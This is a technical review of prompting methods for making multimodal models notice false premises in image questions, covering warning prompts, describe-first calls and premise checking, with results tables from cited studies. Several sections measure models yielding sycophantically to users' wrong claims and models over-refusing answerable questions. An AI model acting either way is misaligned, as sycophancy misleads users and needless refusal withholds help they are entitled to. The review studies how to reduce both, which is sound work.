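In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a one-sentence warning before the user's question: "Please check if the image contains mentioned information and answer the question". They compared this prompt with two kinds of training on MMMC, a set of 20,000 questions with false premises about objects, attributes and relationships. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, worked best of the three. Zhang and colleagues caution that the prompt's effect depends heavily on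 the model and the wording.

MMMC originally contained only questions with false premises. An updated version, used in *CAER* (2026), pairs each one with a true-premise question about the same image and measures how often a model refuses the true-premise question. This version would work well for testing warnings.

### Permission to refuse and the place of the warning

A warning can raise the catch rate without making the model examine the image more carefully. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* by changing only the instruction. They gave three open models from 2025 900 questions that could not be answered from the images. Of these, 188 had a false premise, and the others depended on missing context, asked for a subjective judgement or described something too vaguely.

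They wrote three instructions. Under the evidence instruction, the model should refuse and explain why if the image doesn't contain enough evidence or the answer is uncertain. Under the general instruction, which doesn't mention the image, it should refuse and briefly explain why if the request "should not be answered". Under the safety instruction, it should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so the results for the safety instruction show the effect of mentioning refusal for an unrelated reason. Each instruction appeared either before or after the question, and the image always came first. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

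| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| Evidence, after the question | 33.3 | 57.3 | 79.9 |
| General, before the question | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| General, after the question | 47.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| Safety, before the question | 27.1 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Safety, after the question | 24.2 | 26.8 | 32.3 |

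The general instruction produced much of the gain that the evidence instruction did, and for the smallest model it produced a larger one. Allowing a model to refuse can therefore account for a large part of the gain. This could help a model such as GPT-5.4 a lot, because it may recognise more false premises than it disputes. For a model that can't tell false premises from true ones, being allowed to refuse would mostly add false alarms.

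Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about eight percentage points in both InternVL3 models but raised it by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across the three instructions, the move changed the response from an answer to a refusal, or the reverse, on 14% to 24% of questions.

A small change in the overall rate can hide many such switches. With the safety instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points, but the model switched from answering to refusing on 6.3% of the questions and from refusing to answering on 7.9%. A tester comparing two wordings should therefore check which replies changed as well as the totals.

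Suresh and colleagues measured how often models refused questions that they should refuse. Their control task, which they used to check retrained and internally altered versions of the models, asks a model to explain what is in the image, so it contains no premise that the model could wrongly dispute. The results therefore show how strongly an instruction can push a model towards refusing, but not how many good questions it would also refuse.

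Models can also object too often. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions whose options included saying that a detail in the question was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose these options too often, which helped it catch misleading questions but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones. It had raised few false alarms in FPCO-Dialog's free-form conversations, so a list of options may have made it more likely to object. Having the option wasn't enough for OmniVinci, which answered 75.4% of ordinary questions about the visuals correctly but caught only 6.6% of the misleading ones.

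### Evidence from newer models, without images

The newest models in these image tests of warnings came out in 2025. For models from 2026, the closest evidence is about sycophancy in conversations without images. *FIGS* (2026) compares the ordinary system prompt, a strict factual prompt and a calibrated prompt on four models. The calibrated prompt keeps the factual prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure, but adds warmth and guidance to recognise what the user has disclosed.

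The calibrated prompt, which named both sycophancy and withholding deserved validation as errors, lowered GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%. With this prompt, models withheld validation in at most two of the 110 cases where the user deserved some. The stricter factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but models withheld validation in 8% to 42% of those cases. Withholding validation is a different error from disputing a true premise, but the pattern is relevant to anyone writing a warning, because the calibrated prompt achieved most of the reduction in sycophancy with far fewer failures.

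In another text-only study, *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately in six models and sometimes backfired. Teaching the models to consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. For the photo of the dog, the equivalent would be to ask the model what it would call the animal if the user had written "dog". Whether this works with images is an open question.

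### Choices in writing a warning

A general warning is short and covers mistakes the builder didn't foresee, while a specific one can name the details that users tend to get wrong. Location is a sensible detail to name because models without a warning did worst on it in FPCO-Dialog. But naming a detail doesn't always help, as the results for false counts in MAD-Bench show.

The warning should also apply only to what an image can show. EchoBench's rule against accepting any unverified claim is too broad for most applications, because users often know things the image doesn't show. A dog's owner knows its name and age, and a patient knows where it hurts. A model that followed the rule strictly would question all of these claims.

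None of these studies directly compares a warning in the system prompt with one in the user's turn. The system prompt is the natural place for a warning that applies to every question, and the builder can change it without altering what users write. Repeating a short warning beside each new question may be worthwhile in a long conversation, since half the models in FPCO-Dialog corrected false premises less often as the conversation went on. Nobody has shown that repetition helps, and the results from Suresh and colleagues suggest testing the warning both before and after the question for each model. Deng and colleagues found that Phi3.5 relied more on the text when it came before the image, so putting the image first is a reasonable default.

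In EchoBench, two examples lowered the sycophancy rate of the eight commercial models by 1.7 to 3.7 points more than the warning did. Each example included an image, which the application would have to send again with every request. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the examples and the warning together, so their joint effect is unknown. A builder who uses examples should include one with a true premise and a plain answer, so that the model doesn't treat every question as a trick.

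The warning should tell the model what to do after it finds a mistake. The evidence instruction tells it to refuse, which is right when the question has no answer but not when the user has only misidentified the dog. Suresh and colleagues would probably count "That's a dog, and its collar is red" as an attempted answer, and therefore a failure to refuse. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) sets a better target for false premises. Its instructions to human graders say that a reply should correct the specific mistake and also answer the new question directly.

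### A short warning for the dog and the cat

A warning that follows these points could read:

> The question may contain a mistake about the image. Check the objects, numbers, colours, positions and written text the question mentions against what you can see. If something is clearly wrong, say so briefly, then answer for what the image does show. If the question has no answer, say why. If nothing is clearly wrong, answer normally and don't mention the check. Accept details that an image can't show, such as names.

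The model should now answer "What colour is the cat's collar?" with "That's a dog, and its collar is red." It should answer the same question about the dog's collar with just "Red". If the dog isn't wearing a hat, the model should answer "What colour is the cat's hat?" by saying that the picture shows a dog without a hat. It should answer "What colour is Rex's collar?" with just "Red", because nothing in the photo contradicts the name.

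The warning can also cause new false alarms when the model misperceives the image. Suppose the user correctly asks about the dog's collar and the model mistakes the dog for a cat. Without the warning, the model would probably answer "Red", and its mistake would do no harm. With the warning, it may tell the user that the animal is a cat. The word "clearly" is meant to limit such replies, but it helps only if the model is less sure of its wrong readings than of its right ones.

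This wording is an example, and a builder should test it on paired true and false questions before relying on it. The builder could also test a third version that keeps the permission to correct the user but omits the list of things to check. If the shorter version catches as many false premises with no more false alarms, the builder can drop the list.

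## Having the model describe the image before it answers

If the prompt contains only a warning, the model's input includes the user's word "cat" but no description of the picture when it starts to answer. If the model describes the image first, its input also includes "a brown dog with a red collar" by the time it answers the question about the collar. The warning paragraph from MAD-Bench included a description step like this.

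### The calls for the dog and the cat

The simplest version takes one call. The builder sends the photo, the question "What colour is the cat's collar?" and an instruction such as "First describe what the image shows, then answer." If all goes well, the model writes that a brown dog with a red collar is sitting on grass, then answers that the animal is a dog and its collar is red. A program can cut the description before the user sees the reply.

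A question-blind description takes two calls:

1. The first call contains the photo and a request such as "Describe everything you can see, including animals, people, objects, colours, numbers, positions and written text." It doesn't contain the user's question. The model returns "A brown dog with a red collar is sitting on grass."
2. The second call contains the photo, this description and the user's question. The model writes the reply that the user sees.

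The builder can also leave the photo out of the second call, so the model answers from the description alone. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this to produce training data in *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-thinking Reasoning*. A multimodal model described each image without seeing the question, and a text-only reasoning model then answered from the description.

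The first call can instead include the question, such as "What colour is the cat's collar?", and ask the model to describe the parts of the image that matter for answering it. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) created training examples this way, using an instruction that asked for a detailed description focused on whatever was relevant to the question.

The description can also be a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Compositional Chain-of-Thought, a prompting method that Mitra and colleagues published in 2024, uses scene graphs in this way. For the photo, the list would contain a brown dog, a red collar and some grass, with the relations "dog wears collar" and "dog sits on grass". The user's cat matches nothing on the list, so the mistake is easy to spot. A scene graph may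 also record positions that a prose description would skip, which could help with the location errors that models rarely catch.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs* that methods based on lists of objects work well on real scenes but often work poorly on charts and mathematical graphs.

### Why the order could help, and how it can fail

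Each piece of a reply depends on the text before it, so a model that starts with a correct description can catch the mistake by comparing "dog" in its description with "cat" in the user's question, instead of comparing a word with a picture. Describing the image first also gives the model a chance to name the animal before answering the question about a cat.

Another advantage of a question-blind description is that the model writes it before the user's claim can affect it. In the one-call version, "cat" is already in the input when the description begins. The model may then write "a brown cat with a red collar", and its own description will support the user's mistake. One of the four signs Islam and colleagues use to label sycophantic reasoning is that the model describes visual features in a way that fits the user's wrong belief, although the image isn't really ambiguous.

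Some indirect evidence suggests that timing matters. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), Ping and colleagues found that fabricated text raised sycophancy when it came with the question but lowered it when it came after the model had answered. A description is a weaker commitment than an answer, though, so the effect may not carry over to descriptions.

Shen and colleagues withheld the question for a related reason. They worried that the model would answer it instead of describing the image. They scored each description by how often the text-only model reached the right answer from it, so a description that gave the answer away could have scored well without being a good description.

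A model that describes the image without seeing the user's claim can't tailor the description to the details that matter. Shen and colleagues tried to cover everything with a prompt of more than 500 words, in which they asked for fonts, arrows, chart values, shadows and facial expressions, among other things. But no description contains everything in a photo. If the model writes only "A brown dog is sitting on grass", the description shows that the animal isn't a cat but can't be used to check a claim about its collar.

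An omission from the description can also lead the model to reject a true claim. Suppose the dog in the photo is wearing a collar and the user asks about it, but the description doesn't mention it. The model may treat the description as complete and reply that the dog isn't wearing a collar. This is more likely if the second call leaves out the photo, because the model then can't check.

A possible compromise is to give the first call the question's topic but not its claims, for example "Describe any animals and what they are wearing." The model would then probably mention the collar without having read the word "cat". However, a person or a program has to write that neutral request for each question, and none of the studies in this section tested the idea.

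### What a correct description is worth

Pi and colleagues tested whether models resist a user's opinion better when they read a description of an image than when they see the image itself. They used yes/no questions about existence, count, position and colour. For each image, they prepared a description with the information needed to answer correctly. If the question was whether a boy's shirt is blue, for example, the description mentioned a boy in a blue shirt. Each model answered from either the image or the description, first without a user's opinion and then with one.

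The user's opinions were mild, such as "I think the answer is [answer] but I'm really not sure". Some were right and some were wrong. In other cases, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." The flip rate is the percentage of answers that changed after the user gave an opinion.

| Model | Flip rate with the image | Flip rate with the description |
|---|---|---|
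| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |

All five models changed their answers less often with the description. Pi and colleagues suggest that models are less sure of what they see than of what they read, because they train on far more text than images. In support of this, they found that flip rates rose when they lowered the images' resolution, but the increase was small. InternVL2-8B's flip rate on a wider set of questions went from 19.5% to 22.2% at a sixteenth of the resolution.

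The average doesn't show how much the description's effect varied with the kind of pressure. InternVL2-8B's score rose from 457 out of 800 with the image to 780 with the description when the user suggested a wrong answer, but fell from 313 to 128 when the user rejected a right answer and told it to try again. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 714 to 685 when the user suggested a wrong answer and rose from 513 to 750 when the user rejected a right one. A false premise is more like a wrong suggestion than a rejected right answer, so GPT-4o's lower flip rate doesn't show that a description would help it with the cat.

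These results are also close to a best case for describe-first prompting, because the descriptions were correct and contained the answer, which made the questions much easier. A model that writes its own description can get it wrong, most likely on the images it would also misread when answering directly.

### What a wrong or incomplete description does

In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le Thi Thanh, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured how different kinds of added text change a model's answers. They gave six open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, three with images and one with video frames. They kept the image, question and options the same and changed only the added text.

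In one example, two boys are building something in the sand. The question is what they are doing, and the options are building castles, tunnelling, fighting and eating. The table gives a version of each text and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no added text. The averages cover all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

| Added text | Example | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
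| True and relevant | The boys are building a sand structure. | +10.2 | +4.1 to +19.8 |
| True but irrelevant to the question | It's a cloudy day at a rocky beach. | −0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| False but favouring no option | The boys are flying a kite. | −0.2 | −1.5 to +2.0 |
| False and favouring a wrong option | The boys are wrestling. | −22.5 | −54.0 to −5.8 |

Even a true description therefore helps only if it contains the detail the question is about. A blind description that omits this detail would probably do little harm in the second call, but the model would have to answer from the image and the question, much as it would have without the description.

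False text lowered scores substantially only when it pointed to a particular wrong answer, as a description does if it includes the user's false claim. This happened even though the prompt warned the models that the text might be irrelevant, incomplete or inaccurate. Larger models didn't reliably lose less. On science questions, the misleading text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 23.8 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 44.0.

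The true and relevant texts came from the datasets' annotations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the others. None came from the tested models, which might treat their own descriptions differently. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and the questions weren't built around false premises. The study supports the idea that an added description can help or hurt a great deal, but it doesn't show how often describing the image first would help a model catch a user's false claim.

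### When the user's claim stays in the input

When a method uses only one call, the model can read the user's words. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tried to limit the influence of those words with a prompt called VIPER. Their test contains about 5,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. After a model answers correctly, a follow-up message pushes it to reconsider. In one version, a senior expert calls the answer inconsistent with medical knowledge. In another, several other experts prefer a different option.

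VIPER has the model do two things in one reply:

1. Acting as a content filter, the model writes a summary of image features, imaging evidence, medical facts, measurements and logical descriptions. It leaves out pressure, criticism, emotional appeals and other people's opinions.
2. Acting as a medical expert, the model cites the visual findings and then chooses an answer.

VIPER's formula for the final answer still includes the user's original message, along with the image and the new summary. Xu and colleagues expect the summary to have more influence because it's closer to the answer, and models tend to give more weight to recent text.

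The paper's measurements only partly support this explanation. In the open models tested, average attention to the pressuring text was 0.076 without a defence and 0.052 with VIPER. A simple instruction to focus on the image lowered it almost as much, to 0.053, but protected far fewer answers.

Xu and colleagues tested each prompt on cases in which a model had given up its correct answer under pressure, and counted how often the model now kept that answer. Averaged over 16 models, it did so in 40.6% of cases with VIPER, 35.8% when told to act as a confident expert, 24.9% when told to focus on the image, and 24.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

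VIPER's lead over the confident-expert prompt is doubtful. The main results give it a 94.7% success rate with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but a breakdown by kind of pressure gives 18.8% for the same model. The breakdown averages about 33% overall, which would put VIPER slightly behind the confident-expert prompt. The samples also seem small, since GPT-4o's percentages fit just 35 cases for each kind of pressure. Some of the questions are poor too, such as one about how a lesion is seen on a bone, which has "meningococcemia", "yes", "2" and "right" as answer choices.

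The kind of pressure most relevant to false premises is what Xu and colleagues call mimicry, in which the message names a wrong option and suggests that parts of the image might support it. VIPER did worst on mimicry, with a success rate of 17.7%, compared with 55.0% for messages about the consequences of a mistake. This makes sense, because a filter can recognise "the family is extremely anxious" as irrelevant to the diagnosis more easily than it can reject a claim about the image. The word "cat" in a question about a collar would be even harder to filter out, since it looks like an ordinary part of the subject.

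In this test, as in EchoBench, the user never pushes the model towards the right answer, so the results can't show whether VIPER makes a model ignore a doctor who correctly points out a mistake.

Pi and colleagues measured both sides, and their study comes closest to a direct comparison of describe-first and plain prompting. They prompted Qwen2-VL-7B to respond in their method's three stages: describing the image, reflecting on the user's opinion and then answering. The table gives the results in per cent.

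| Outcome | Plain prompt | Staged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the user was wrong | 13.0 | 35.1 |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the user was right | 34.4 | 60.0 |

The staged prompt made the model follow the user more often in both cases. Treating the second row as hits and the first as false alarms gives a d′ of 0.72 with the plain prompt and 0.64 with the staged one. This calculation is only approximate because the two rows cover different questions, but it gives no sign that describing the image first helped the model tell good advice from bad.

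The result comes from one model released in 2024, and the reflection stage may have done more harm than the description. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer they have reached in their reasoning, and a stage devoted to the user's opinion gives them a chance to do so. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a description in the same reply will keep the model from being swayed by the user.

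None of the studies in this section compares describe-first and plain prompting on questions that presuppose a false claim and matched questions that presuppose a true one. The studies show that correct, relevant text can make models more accurate and less likely to change their answers. They don't establish that a model's own description helps it catch more false claims, and they provide even less evidence about its effect on false alarms.

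### Effects on ordinary questions

Most users' premises are true, so describe-first prompting also has to work on ordinary questions. VDGD, an early method that Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2024, seemed promising for this. They had found that models could often describe an image correctly, and could answer a reworded question that didn't need the image, but failed when they had to combine the two. The researchers intended VDGD to correct this failure.

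The method has two parts, and only the first is prompting. The model describes the image, and a program puts the description in front of the user's instruction. The second part changes how the model chooses each token of its answer. The program keeps only the tokens that the model already considers plausible and gives each token w a new score:

score(w) = −minⱼ KL(one-hot(w) ‖ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position j in the prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. One-hot(w) gives all the probability to w, so the divergence is −log pⱼ(w). The score is therefore the logarithm of the highest probability the model gave w at any position in the prompt.

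Tokens that would have fitted somewhere in the description become more likely in the answer. But the prompt also contains the user's question, so a false word in the question, such as "cat", might become more likely too. Adjusting the likelihoods this way requires the model's probabilities throughout the prompt, which builders usually can't get through an ordinary API.

GPT-4 Turbo graded the replies from 1 to 5. On the maths benchmark MathVista, VDGD raised LLaVA-1.5's average from 1.65 to 2.19. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, it raised Qwen2-VL's from 2.39 to 2.91. These gains come from both parts of VDGD together, so the prompt alone probably won't match them.

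VDGD did less well on questions about whether something was in the image. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) reports that VDGD fell behind on the hardest part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image. The paper's explanation is that the model's description may itself contain things that aren't there. The description prompt also included the user's instruction, so the question could influence the description.

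More recent results for prompting alone are mostly negative. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) compares direct answers with answers to a prompt that asks for a caption, then reasoning, then a conclusion. It also reports results for Compositional Chain-of-Thought on one of the models. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

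| Model | Subject | Direct answer | Caption first | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language | 45.5 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Common sense | 57.6 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Social science | 29.6 | 27.6 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Natural science | 36.4 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Language | 68.7 | 63.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Common sense | 77.8 | 54.7 | not tested |
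| Qwen2-VL-7B | Social science | 38.9 | 37.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Natural science | 54.2 | 47.1 | not tested |

Direct answers were more accurate in every row. The scene graph did worst on the language questions, whose images are mostly text. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' criticism that lists of objects suit only some images.

The caption may not be the main cause of the losses. When Sharma and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B reason step by step without a caption, it still scored lower in three of the four subjects than when it answered directly. Adding the caption to the reasoning raised scores in two subjects and lowered them in the other two. The format can also be a problem. LLaVA-1.5-13B had more trouble following the template than the smaller model did, and its common-sense score fell from 66.2% to 41.8%.

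The one exception was a set of science questions from MMMU, on which the caption-first prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 28.4%. Judging by those percentages, the set may have had as few as 74 questions, in which case the model answered five more correctly. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones follow templates much better, so their losses probably won't be the same size. A builder should still check accuracy on ordinary questions as well as catches and false alarms.

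### What it costs

A description in the same reply needs no extra call, but the user has to wait for the model to write it. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B's output averaged 64 to 105 tokens, depending on the subject, whereas a direct multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. When Pi and colleagues timed 1,200 questions on one graphics processor, the run took 2 minutes 9 seconds without staged reasoning and 7 minutes 39 seconds with it, about 3.6 times as long.

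Asking for the description in a separate call may mean sending the image twice. As an invented example, suppose the image takes 1,000 tokens, the instructions and question in each call take 100, the description takes 150 and the answer takes 30.

| Set-up | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 | 1,100 | 30 |
| Description and answer in one reply | 1 | 1,100 | 180 |
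| Separate description, image in both calls | 2 | 2,350 | 180 |
| Separate description, image in the first call only | 2 | 1,350 | 180 |

A question-blind description doesn't depend on the user's question, so the program can request it as soon as the user uploads the photo, while the user is still typing. It can then reuse the description for every later question about that photo. The program can't request a description aimed at the question until the user has asked it, and the model has to write a new one each time.

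### Setting up and testing a description

For most applications, the two-call version with a blind description and the photo in both calls is the most sensible one to try first. It keeps the user's claim out of the description, and the model can still look at the photo for anything the description left out. The second call could include an instruction like this:

> These notes on the image were written before the user asked a question. They may be wrong or leave out things that are in the image, so check them against it. If the question is clearly wrong about something visible, say so briefly, then answer based on what the image shows.

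The last sentence is a warning prompt, so comparing this setup with a plain question would mix the effects of the warning and the description. A tester should give the same warning to a version without the description and run both on the same pairs of true and false questions. A third version, with the description and answer in one reply, would show whether the extra call is worth making.

The saved descriptions also help explain failures, such as when the image shows a dog and the model answers "Red" to the question about the cat's collar. If the description mentions a dog, the model has accepted the false premise despite describing the image correctly, and a clearer instruction may help. If it mentions a cat, the model has misread the image, and no change to the second call is likely to fix that reliably. If it doesn't mention the animal at all, the first prompt needs work. A builder can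 find such gaps before launch by borrowing the scoring method from Shen and colleagues and having a text-only model answer a few hundred typical questions from the descriptions alone, several times each. Questions that it keeps getting wrong point to details that the descriptions omit or misstate.

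## Listing the question's premises and checking each against the image

Premise checking turns each assumption in the user's question into a direct question, such as "Is there a cat?", which the model answers from the image. A general description of the image, by contrast, may leave out the detail that the user got wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, worked on models that gave an answer to every question about an image, however badly the question fitted. Such a model might reply "Red" when asked the colour of a bird in a picture of a dog. They defined a premise as a fact that a question implies about its image, and distinguished three kinds:

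- An object premise is that something is there, such as a man or a racket.
- An attribute premise is that the thing has some property, such as a car being red.
- A relation premise is that two things stand in some relation, such as a man holding a racket.

The question "What brand of racket is the man holding?" has two object premises (a man and a racket) and one relation premise (he is holding it).

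Mahendru and colleagues extracted premises with a parser that turned each question into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. The parser couldn't always separate what a question assumes from what it asks. "Is the little girl moving?" assumes there is a little girl but not that she is moving, and "How many giraffes are in the image?" doesn't assume there are any giraffes. They left out existence and counting questions for this reason. A language model can now extract the premises, but its instructions should include this distinction. If it lists "the collar is red" as a premise of "Is the collar red?", the program may treat a valid question as having a false premise.

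Their dataset, Question Relevance Prediction and Explanation (QRPE), has 53,911 questions, each with a matching image and a similar one in which one premise is false. About 93% of the false premises concern objects and the rest attributes. The researchers trained several small models to judge whether a question fitted its image. When a model also received the extracted premises, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 73.3% in one case and by a point or less in two others, although the question already contained the same information.

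Mahendru and colleagues also argued that a reply should name the false premise. "There is no cat" can correct the user's mistaken belief, whereas "This question doesn't fit the image" leaves the user to work out what is wrong. Their own detector of individual false premises was only 61.1% accurate, so they could not yet do this reliably.

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on text questions in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* Five people compared replies to 100 unanswerable questions. They preferred replies that named the unverified assumption over both a plain "This question is unanswerable" and replies that gave an irrelevant sentence as the reason, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. The study didn't test whether the replies corrected anyone's beliefs.

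### The steps for the dog and the cat

For "What colour is the cat's collar?", the full procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the premises. A text-only call receives the question without the photo. It returns "There is a cat" and "The cat is wearing a collar", and notes that the second depends on the first.
2. Turn each premise into a question. These are "Is there a cat?" and "Is the cat wearing a collar?"
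3. Answer the questions. A call with the photo, but without the user's question, returns "No, the animal is a dog" and "Yes, the dog is wearing a collar."
4. Combine the verdicts. The program records that the user was wrong about the animal and right about the collar.
5. Answer or correct. The last call receives the photo, the user's question and the verdicts. It returns "That's a dog, and its collar is red."

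If the user asks about the dog's collar, both checks pass and the last call returns "Red". A builder can also put all five steps into one prompt, which saves calls but leaves the user's wording in the model's input during the checks.

The dependency in the first step follows a rule from research on image generators. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) arranges the claims in a description so that a claim about a motorcycle's colour counts only if there is a motorcycle. *FIHA* (2024) applies the rule to tests of multimodal models, so a model that gets the existence question wrong also fails every question that depends on it. In premise checking, dropping the dependent questions would leave the user's question about the collar unanswered, so the model has to answer them about the dog.

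Extraction can go wrong too. Kim and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 82.7% were valid. Some of the rest were ungrammatical, and others weren't assumed by the question. From "bachelor's degree", for example, the program would produce the presupposition that a bachelor has a degree. Language models are better at this. In a study from October 2026, one of the researchers judged that Qwen2.5-32B had split 96 of 100 statements into parts without adding or losing anything.

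### Which false premises models miss

*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides false premises more finely, into thirteen kinds at three levels set by the ability a model needs to recognise the mistake.

| Level | Kinds of premise |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | Existence, visual attributes, numbers, states, written text, meaning of symbols |
| Cognitive | Spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotional states, type of scene |
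| Reasoning | Logical relations, common-sense knowledge |

The list is useful when writing an extraction prompt because some kinds of premise are easy to overlook. For example, "Why is the dog sad?" has two premises, that there is a dog and that it is sad, and the second is much harder to check.

Two AI models wrote questions with true and false premises about ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues report an overall score and two precision scores, which measure how often a model is right when it treats a premise as false and when it treats one as true. If the overall score is plain accuracy, these three scores determine the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of questions with a false premise. That share comes out at almost exactly half for every model, so the overall score probably is plain accuracy. The table shows the overall scores and the calculated rates, in per cent.

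| Model | Perceptual | Cognitive | Reasoning | All | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.3 | 62.4 | 32 | 7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 60.1 | 67.1 | 82.2 | 65.9 | 51 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8 | 65.7 | 81.7 | 72.0 | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 71.2 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 64 | 12 |

Guessing would score about 50%. The two stronger models did worst at the cognitive level, which includes spatial relations, much as models in FPCO-Dialog did worst on location. All four did best at the reasoning level, perhaps because a premise that defies common sense sounds odd even without the picture. The pipeline was fully automatic, so some labels are probably wrong. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to analyse the premise before answering, which raised its overall score to 79.5%.

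### Whether splitting a claim into parts helps

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) is the closest test of the splitting step. It used SNLI-VE, a set of photos paired with statements, where a model decides whether the photo supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A language model first split each statement into atomic facts, which are separate claims that make sense on their own. Two multimodal models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, then judged the statements in four ways.

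| Method | Best accuracy on 17,901 statements |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole statement | 75.4% |
| Judge the listed facts together | 75.7% |
| Split the statement and judge the facts in one reply | 76.5% |
| Judge each fact in a separate call | About one point below the whole statement |

Judging each fact in a separate call fixed 468 errors that came from judging whole statements but introduced 644 new ones, a net loss of 176 statements, or about one percentage point. Nearly 64% of the statements contained only one fact, so the two methods used practically the same prompt for them. Almost all of the loss must therefore come from the roughly 6,500 statements with more than one fact, where it amounts to about 2.7 points.

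Vethiappan and colleagues give two reasons. First, a fact loses its context when a model judges it alone. Suppose a photo shows a dog with a red collar on the floor and a dog without a collar on the sofa, and the user asks about "the dog on the sofa with the red collar". "Is there a dog on the sofa?" and "Is there a dog with a red collar?" both get a correct "yes", but neither dog fits the description. Second, the program combines the separate verdicts by a fixed rule, so one wrong verdict can make the result wrong. In the version that judged the listed facts together, the prompt described them as connected parts of one statement.

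The best form of splitting gained only 1.1 points, and changing the wording of the prompt sometimes had a larger effect. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to set out its evidence before judging the listed facts raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5%, but asking InternVL3-8B for evidence before it judged whole statements lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 72.3%.

The study's highest accuracy, 80.3%, came from combining prompting with a small trained classifier, which predicts the right label from the pattern of twelve answers per statement. A simple majority vote among the twelve answers reached 76.9%.

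SNLI-VE also differs from the false-premise problem because its models judge statements instead of answering questions. A model that has to say whether "The cat has a red collar" is true can't just name a colour without checking that there is a cat. Splitting might help more with questions, where being asked for an answer can lead the model to overlook the mistake, but this study can't show that.

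### Keeping the checks away from the draft

Chain-of-Verification, a method for text, takes the opposite approach on whether to use separate calls. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer those questions and then revise the draft. Their central rule is that the model shouldn't see the draft while answering the questions, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

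"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" reports a test in which Llama 65B wrote biographies and then checked its drafts by answering questions about them. The biographies scored 55.9 for factual accuracy without checks and 60.8 when one prompt held the draft, the questions and their answers. The score rose to 63.7 when the model answered each question in a separate prompt, and to 71.4 with an extra step that compared each answer with the draft.

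The checks also removed correct facts, which is much like disputing a true premise. When the model listed people with a given profession who were born in a given city, the best version of the method cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68. But it also cut the average number of right names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Chain-of-Verification seems to support separate calls, while the SNLI-VE results count against them. The two can be reconciled because they withhold different information from the model. Chain-of-Verification hides the draft, which could bias the model. Making a separate call for each atomic fact hides the other facts, which the model may need to identify which dog the question is about. A check such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" needs no such context.

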